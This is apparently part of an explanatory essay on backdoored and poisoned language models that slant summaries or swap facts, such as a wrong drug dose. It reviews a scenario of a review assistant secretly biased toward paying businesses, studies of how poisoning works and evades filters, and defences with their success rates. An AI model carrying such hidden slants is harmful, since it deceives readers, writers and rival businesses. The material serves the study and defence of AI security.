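Small effects can matter when a system has many users. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If a slant changed the minds of 1 percent of the people it reached, it would have to reach 2 million to change 20,000 minds, and all 20,000 people would have to vote accordingly. A slant that small would be nearly impossible to see in opinion polls, whose margins of error are usually several percentage points.

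In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong results in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion. If superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, he reasons, its effects should be visible by now. This is a good argument against large effects, but it has less force against a slant of a point or so, which nobody would expect to see.

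### One wrong dose, sum or name

A fact swap can harm readers without changing their opinions. For example, a hospital letter might tell a patient to take 2.5 milligrams of a drug, while a summary of the letter gives the dose as 25 milligrams. A patient with no prior belief about the dose could overdose after reading the summary once.

Slanted text and factual errors therefore distribute harm differently. A slant that shifts opinion among 1,000 readers by 1 percentage point changes about ten minds, slightly and perhaps temporarily. A wrong dose in a summary might not affect 999 of those readers, because they check the label or already know the right amount, but put the last one in hospital. The average effects reported in the persuasion experiments would hardly reflect this harm.

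The damage a wrong fact does depends largely on whether the reader has a way to catch it before acting. A patient can check the label on the bottle and perhaps ask a pharmacist. Someone who pays an invoice from a summary may have only the summary, and could lose money to a wrong sum or account number before anyone checks the original. News readers rarely act on a figure straight away, but they may repeat it. Someone could cite the £24 million figure for the sea wall at the next council meeting, where somebody else might well correct it.

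Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the beliefs their model had planted. But a correction can't reverse an overdose that has already happened, and someone has to find the error before it can be corrected.

A wrong name in a summary can harm someone who never read it. If a court report names Calder as a witness but the summary names her as the defendant, the error harms her, though it may not harm the reader. It may also hurt the newspaper that published the report. ASIS International notes that a news outlet can lose credibility when an assistant attributes false information to it, and a reader of the false summary would have good reason to think the newspaper made the mistake.

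### A review-writing assistant with paying clients

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, the paper that introduced BadSwitch, describes a scenario that harms several groups of people. A company runs a popular platform with an assistant that helps users write reviews of films, games and other products. The company secretly sells "reputation management" to some businesses. When the trigger is present, the assistant produces reviews that are far too positive or too negative. Otherwise it behaves normally.

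BadSwitch's trigger has to be in the input. The company controls the platform, so it could easily add the trigger whenever a user reviews a client. A hidden instruction would be even simpler, but an employee or regulator who inspected the instructions could find it. The paper doesn't test whether BadSwitch can produce slanted reviews. The virtual prompt injection experiments are better evidence that a model can learn to favour or disparage a chosen subject in fluent prose.

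A customer might start to review a mediocre lunch at the Quayside Café, which pays the company that provides the writing assistant. The assistant suggests a sentence about the friendly staff but nothing about the cold soup. The customer accepts the sentence because the staff were friendly.

This customer is the first person harmed. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated assistant and found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The customer can believe every sentence in the review and still publish a better opinion of the café than they held at lunch. They may even come to hold that opinion, as people did in the autocomplete experiments. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that an assistant's wording changes how readers perceive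 both the writer and the writer's opinions. If the assistant had been slanted against the café, the café's owner would have blamed the customer, whose name is on the review.

*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes an early experiment close to this situation. Thirty-eight people each reviewed four real restaurants on their phones. The keyboard suggested phrases that leaned positive for two of the reviews and less positive for the other two. Independent raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the others. That gap was 77% as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant.

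The amount of negative content didn't change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average. The positive suggestions were not measurably more positive than the keyboard's normal ones, which already leaned positive because of the reviews it had learned from. An ordinary keyboard would therefore have made reviews of most restaurants just as positive. The harm in the scenario would come from treating businesses differently, so the experiment's comparison of two kinds of suggestions fits it quite well.

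Some participants noticed that the suggestions didn't match what they wanted to say, and one felt that the suggestions "were guiding my writing". But participants commented more favourably overall on the positive suggestions, so customers might well prefer the assistant that misrepresents them.

People who read the reviews are harmed next, when they choose the Quayside over a better café. They have almost no way to detect the problem. Each review comes from a real customer who ate there, so looking for fake accounts would turn up nothing, and reading more reviews doesn't help if the same assistant helped write them. Star ratings might be a little more reliable than the text. In Arnold and colleagues' study, participants raised their ratings by 0.27 stars after writing with the positive suggestions and by 0.10 stars after writing with the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

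The café across the road, which didn't pay, loses customers even if the assistant writes nothing negative about it, because people compare it with the Quayside. If the company also sells negative reviews of competitors, the café's owner may spend money fixing faults that customers didn't really mind. The Quayside gets more business, but its owner no longer learns from reviews that the soup is cold.

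## Can such a backdoor be found or removed?

Researchers have removed some backdoors almost completely, but most of those made a model insult users, refuse requests or give harmful answers. Slant has been harder to remove. In tests on assistants slanted against Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, the one defence that worked reliably needed a clean copy of the same model.

A defender's options depend on what they can see. A developer has the training data, someone who downloads a model has its weights (parameters), and a customer of an online service has only the model's answers.

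### Filtering the training data

Yan and colleagues found that filtering training data by quality was an effective defence against virtual prompt injection. The developer scores every training example for quality and discards those that score badly. This can work because slanted answers are often worse. When Yan and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to be negative about OpenAI, the average rating GPT-4 gave the answers fell from 7.1 to 4.7 out of 10.

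For abortion, however, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 6.7. The same model, which also wrote Alpaca's ordinary training data, averaged 6.5 on general requests. A cut-off strict enough to remove most of the slanted answers about abortion would probably remove much of the clean data too.

Thota and Nilizadeh look instead for examples that have an outsized effect on the trained model. They use an influence function, which estimates how the model's loss on a test text would change if one training example counted slightly more:

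$$I = -\,\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train})$$

$L$ is the training loss, and $\nabla L$ lists how steeply the loss on one example rises or falls as each parameter increases. $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla L(\text{train})$ estimates how far the parameters would move if the training example counted more, and multiplying that movement by $\nabla L(\text{test})$ gives the resulting change in the loss on the test text.

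In a model with one parameter, each of these is a single number. Suppose the curvature is 2, the slope on a clean test article is −0.5 and the slope on a poisoned example is 6. Each unit of extra weight on the poisoned example would move the parameter by −6/2 = −3 and raise the test loss by −0.5 × −3 = 1.5. An ordinary example with a slope of 0.4 would raise it by only 0.1. Thota and Nilizadeh expect poisoned examples to stand out because a gloomy summary of a cheerful article contradicts the rest of the data, so the model has to change a lot to fit it.

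Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a real language model, so the method approximates it. It averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and keeps the 20% of examples with the largest influence in either direction. Automatic checks then look for reversed sentiment, toxic language, claims the article doesn't support and unequal treatment of demographic groups.

Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned, but it is less clear how many poisoned examples the method missed. In one test, 10% of the training summaries for BART had an altered fact. The first step kept the top 20% of examples by influence, which included 81% of the altered ones. The paper reports that the full method found 90%, but the later checks can't find examples that the first step dropped, so the 90% is probably a share of the 81%. If so, the method found about 73% of the poisoned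 examples and would leave about 270 out of 1,000. Yan and colleagues needed only 52 to slant Alpaca's answers about Biden, although that was a different task.

To repair the model, Thota and Nilizadeh run training in reverse on the flagged examples, which makes the model less likely to write those summaries. They stop early if ROUGE on clean articles drops too far. Across nine models, this removed the poisoned behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and in 82% to 85% of cases when the attack had altered facts. ROUGE-1 fell by no more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's higher figure, up to 96%, measures how far the summarisers returned to their original style. Poisoning had made them copy more from their sources, and the repair mostly reversed this.

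Deleting the flagged examples and retraining from scratch worked better than reverse training, with a reported recovery of 100%, but took 18 minutes instead of 14. Reverse training saves much more time on larger models, which can take hours to retrain.

None of these attacks had a trigger, and a backdoor that has one might be harder to find this way. Slanted examples about Mayor Calder might have little influence on 1,000 documents that never mention her. The sentiment check would also miss a mild slant, such as a negative summary of a neutral article, because it flags only complete reversals between positive and negative.

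### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen any poison the filters missed, rather than weaken it as a developer might hope.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's behavior from data like this if both started as the same model. But when they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of the lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

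An experiment with bird names gave a similar result without a second model. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and got a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. At most 10% of the models' replies to Michael on other subjects sounded like a person from that century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current names raised the share to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for another small model.

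Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the same task with the same name, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task of continuing lists, and the model has no reason to use German in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

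$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and adding more makes no difference. In the experiment, the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

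Checking datasets one at a time can miss a backdoor. A developer could train a test model on a supplier's data, see nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a working backdoor by mixing that data with their own.

Clean data can still help if it contains the trigger. Adding ordinary answers about Biden weakened Alpaca's slant against him, because they showed the model that his name didn't always go with criticism. The clean examples in the German experiment never mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test slanted summaries, so it is unclear how often this would happen with the attacks described here.

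### Repairing a slanted model

Das and colleagues tested two defences on their slanted assistants. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause unusual jumps. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a trusted model beside it. If the suspect model gives a word piece a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with one from the trusted model. For example, if the suspect model gave "pushed" a probability of 0.6 after "Mayor Calder" and the trusted model gave it 0.05, CleanGen might replace "pushed".

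The table shows average negativity on a scale from 0 to 1. The untampered model scored 0.13 and answered 46% of MMLU exam questions correctly. Each cell has two figures because Das and colleagues trained two versions of every attack.

| Attack | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | Exam score after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 and 0.48 | 0.39 and 0.44 | 0.14 and 0.13 | 40% and 33% |
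| Preference training | 0.29 and 0.26 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.13 and 0.14 | 29% and 29% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 32% and 32% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 38% and 38% |
| Composite backdoor | 0.21 and 0.17 | 0.15 and 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.13 | 40% and 40% |

CROW reduced the weaker slants but barely changed the strongest attack. Its effect on virtual prompt injection also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. In the version whose average started at 0.48, negativity about abortion fell from about 0.49 to 0.21, while negativity about Biden rose from 0.49 to about 0.58. CROW also left every group of models with exam scores 6 to 17 points below the untampered model's.

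CleanGen reduced the effect of every attack to about the level of an untampered model, and exam scores stayed at about 46%. Das and colleagues point out that it requires two models in memory at once, which doubles the computing overhead. A more basic problem is that their trusted model was the untampered version of the suspect one, and anyone who has the untampered version could use it instead. CleanGen would be more useful if a smaller or older trusted model could correct a better one, but this experiment doesn't show whether it can.

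### Filtering inputs and retraining

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* reports how well BadSwitch withstood two simpler defences. One was ONION, an input filter that removes words if the text becomes much more predictable without them. The other was partial retraining on clean data. The table gives BadSwitch's success rate on Switch Transformer, in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Input filter | Retraining |
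|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 79.2 | 74.6 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 99.5 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| C4 (web text) | 96.4 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 80.0 | 65.0 | 68.1 |

Filtering lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 26 percentage points and retraining lowered it by 7 to 16, but the attack still worked on most triggered inputs. Some of the differences between the defences could be due to chance, since the C4 test may have had only about 55 triggered examples. The researchers did not try either defence on the backdoor that put errors in summaries.

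A filter of this kind depends on the trigger being an odd word. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested ONION on a version of Llama 2 with a backdoor that made it rude. When the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", the filter cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 29%. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, the rate fell only from 96% to 87%. A mayor's name would not stand out in a report about her own council, so the filter would be unlikely to remove it, and removing it would spoil the summary anyway.

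### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Two methods from 2026 did much better by adding an extra backdoor to the model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender trains the suspect model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger the defender chose, then trains it to behave properly on inputs with that trigger. This tends to remove the unknown backdoor as well.

The researchers think it works because backdoors with the same purpose use similar mechanisms inside the model. They measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity and scored how closely the directions of these changes matched, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs of backdoors with the same type of trigger usually scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers, while pairs with different types scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

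The defence was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. It cut the attacks' success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. On one of these models, another defence, CROW, left the rate at 76–91%.

However, the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult people did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. In the paper's "negative sentiment" test, the defence cut the attack's success rate from at least 96% to no more than 3%, but the attacker's output was the fixed phrase "You are stupid". A defender who suspected a hidden slant could try planting a slant against an invented politician and then removing it, but the researchers did not test this.

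Kim and Lee's defence doesn't require the developer to guess what misbehaviour the backdoor causes. During training, the developer adds four triggers, each paired with a string of random words, to 4% of the data. The aim is for the model to treat these triggers and the attacker's alike. The developer then uses only 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when it sees the four known triggers. On two models and four kinds of trigger, this reduced rude answers from 49–96% of triggered requests to less than 1%. Ordinary retraining on the same 128 examples mostly left the backdoor in place.

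The defence made the model worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 90% of instructions correctly when Kim and Lee trained it on clean data. The attack reduced this to between 78% and 85%, depending on the trigger, and the defence lowered it by a further 1 to 6 points. Only a developer can use the method, because it changes how the model is trained.

It is uncertain whether either method would remove a slant or a fact swap. An insult and a polite answer differ in almost every word, so repair training has an obvious difference to work with, but a slanted summary may differ from a fair one only in using "pushed" instead of "proposed".

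### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor who could identify the trigger would know what to test. Khilar found a way to identify it in small models without running them.

The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the base model that somebody fine-tuned to make it. For each word piece $w$ in the vocabulary, it calculates a number $s_w$ for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that piece. A backdoor that watches for a particular word should produce a large value for it. But fine-tuning tends to produce large values for the same word pieces even without a backdoor. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary this way for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each value with the values from several clean fine-tuned models:

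$$z_w = \frac{s_w - \text{average of } s_w \text{ in clean models}}{\text{standard deviation of } s_w \text{ in clean models}}$$

It then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the word piece with the highest $z_w$. For the model that agreed with wrong answers after "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top result was part of the real trigger. An auditor could then try phrases containing the top result.

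Khilar did not test models much larger than a billion parameters, and other research cited in the paper suggests that backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. One method for classifying models as clean or poisoned from their weights scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Khilar's method is also worst at reading triggers made of common words. A politician's surname might be rare enough to stand out, but a topic such as abortion can be discussed in many different words.

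Methods that run the model can search for triggers too. Khilar cites one that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Attackers who know how a defence works can adapt to it, and some of the attackers Khilar simulated reduced the method's success to zero.

### Testing a model from the outside

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for model spinning that needs no access to the model's weights or training data. The tester lists names that an attacker might have chosen, inserts each one into many texts, and measures how much the model's outputs change. A name that changes the outputs far more than the others do may be the backdoor's trigger.

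To decide what counts as "far more", the test uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one extreme value can't distort much. If $d_t$ is the average change caused by name $t$, and $m$ is the median of these changes over all the names, the basic score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|d_t - m|}{\text{median of } |d_s - m| \text{ over all names } s}$$

Suppose five names change a summariser's output by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.30. The median is 0.12, and the distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.18. The median of those distances is 0.01, so the fifth name scores 0.18/0.01 = 18. The same name would be only about 2 standard deviations from the average, because its own extreme value increases the standard deviation.

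Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test with a list of 40 names and concluded that it can detect a spun model when the trigger is on the list. The tester doesn't need to know which slant the attacker chose. Testing 40 names on 1,000 articles would take 40,000 summaries, which a company could afford. But a list of 40 famous people and brands would not include the mayor of Harrow Bay, and a list of every local politician would be very long.

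A high score doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Untampered Alpaca was far more negative about Donald Trump than about Kamala Harris, so a famous name can change a model's tone without an attack. Running the same test on the base model would help show whether the slant was already there or was added later.

Thota and Nilizadeh's test needs no list of names. The tester makes small changes to an article's opening sentences without altering their meaning, then measures how often the summariser omits those sentences. The sensitivity score is the increase in the omission rate divided by the original rate. If a summariser normally omits 8% of opening sentences, a score of 3 means it omits 32% after the changes, and a score of 8.2 means it omits about 74%.

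Clean models averaged 3.0, and poisoned ones averaged between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on how much of their data was poisoned. With a cut-off of 7.5, the test flagged every poisoned model and no clean ones. However, these models had no trigger, and their behaviour had changed on every article. A backdoored summariser that behaves normally unless Calder is mentioned might well pass unless the tester happened to use articles about her.

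### Checking a summary against its source

Readers and companies that use summarisers can't usually inspect or repair the model, but they can check its summaries. Checking works much better for fact swaps than for slant. The table compares the two bad summaries of the Harrow Bay story with the original article.

| Detail | Article | Summary with a fact swap | Slanted summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the plan | Mayor Ines Calder | Calder's plan | Calder "pushed" it |
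| The vote | 7 to 4 | 7 to 4 | "A split council" |
| The cost | £2.4 million | **£24 million** | "Costly" |
| Objections | Two councillors, about the library budget | None mentioned | "Protests that libraries would pay" |

A simple program could find the wrong cost by searching the article for every name and number in the summary, because "£24 million" doesn't appear in the article.

The same program would find no errors in the slanted summary, which contains no numbers and whose only name is correct. "Protests" is a strong word for two objections, but few checkers would call it false.

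Even for facts, checking that names and numbers appear in the article isn't enough. A summary that said "two councillors voted against the plan" would pass because the word "two" is in the article, even though four voted against. Catching that error requires comparing whole claims, as factual-consistency checkers do, but they also miss some errors. For a drug dose or a bank account number, the summariser would be safer if it displayed the original sentence next to the figure so that the reader could compare them.

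A reader can also give the same article to a second model and compare the summaries. If one gives the cost as £2.4 million and the other as £24 million, the reader knows to check the article. Comparing tone is harder because two fair summaries can differ considerably in wording and detail. If the second model writes "proposed" where the first wrote "pushed", that is only weak evidence of slant.

A company can learn more by comparing two summarisers over many articles. Suppose one is negative in 60% of its summaries about Calder and the other in 35%, but both are negative in 40% of their summaries about other mayors. The 25-point gap is then specific to Calder. The company still can't tell which model is slanted, since the second might be too positive about her, or whether anybody planted the slant.

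The comparison also depends on the models being independent. Many summarisers start from the same few open models or train on the same public datasets, and a backdoor in one of these could spread to every summariser that uses it. Two summarisers trained on the same poisoned dataset might both write that Calder "pushed" the plan through, and a reader who compared them would take the word for a fair description.
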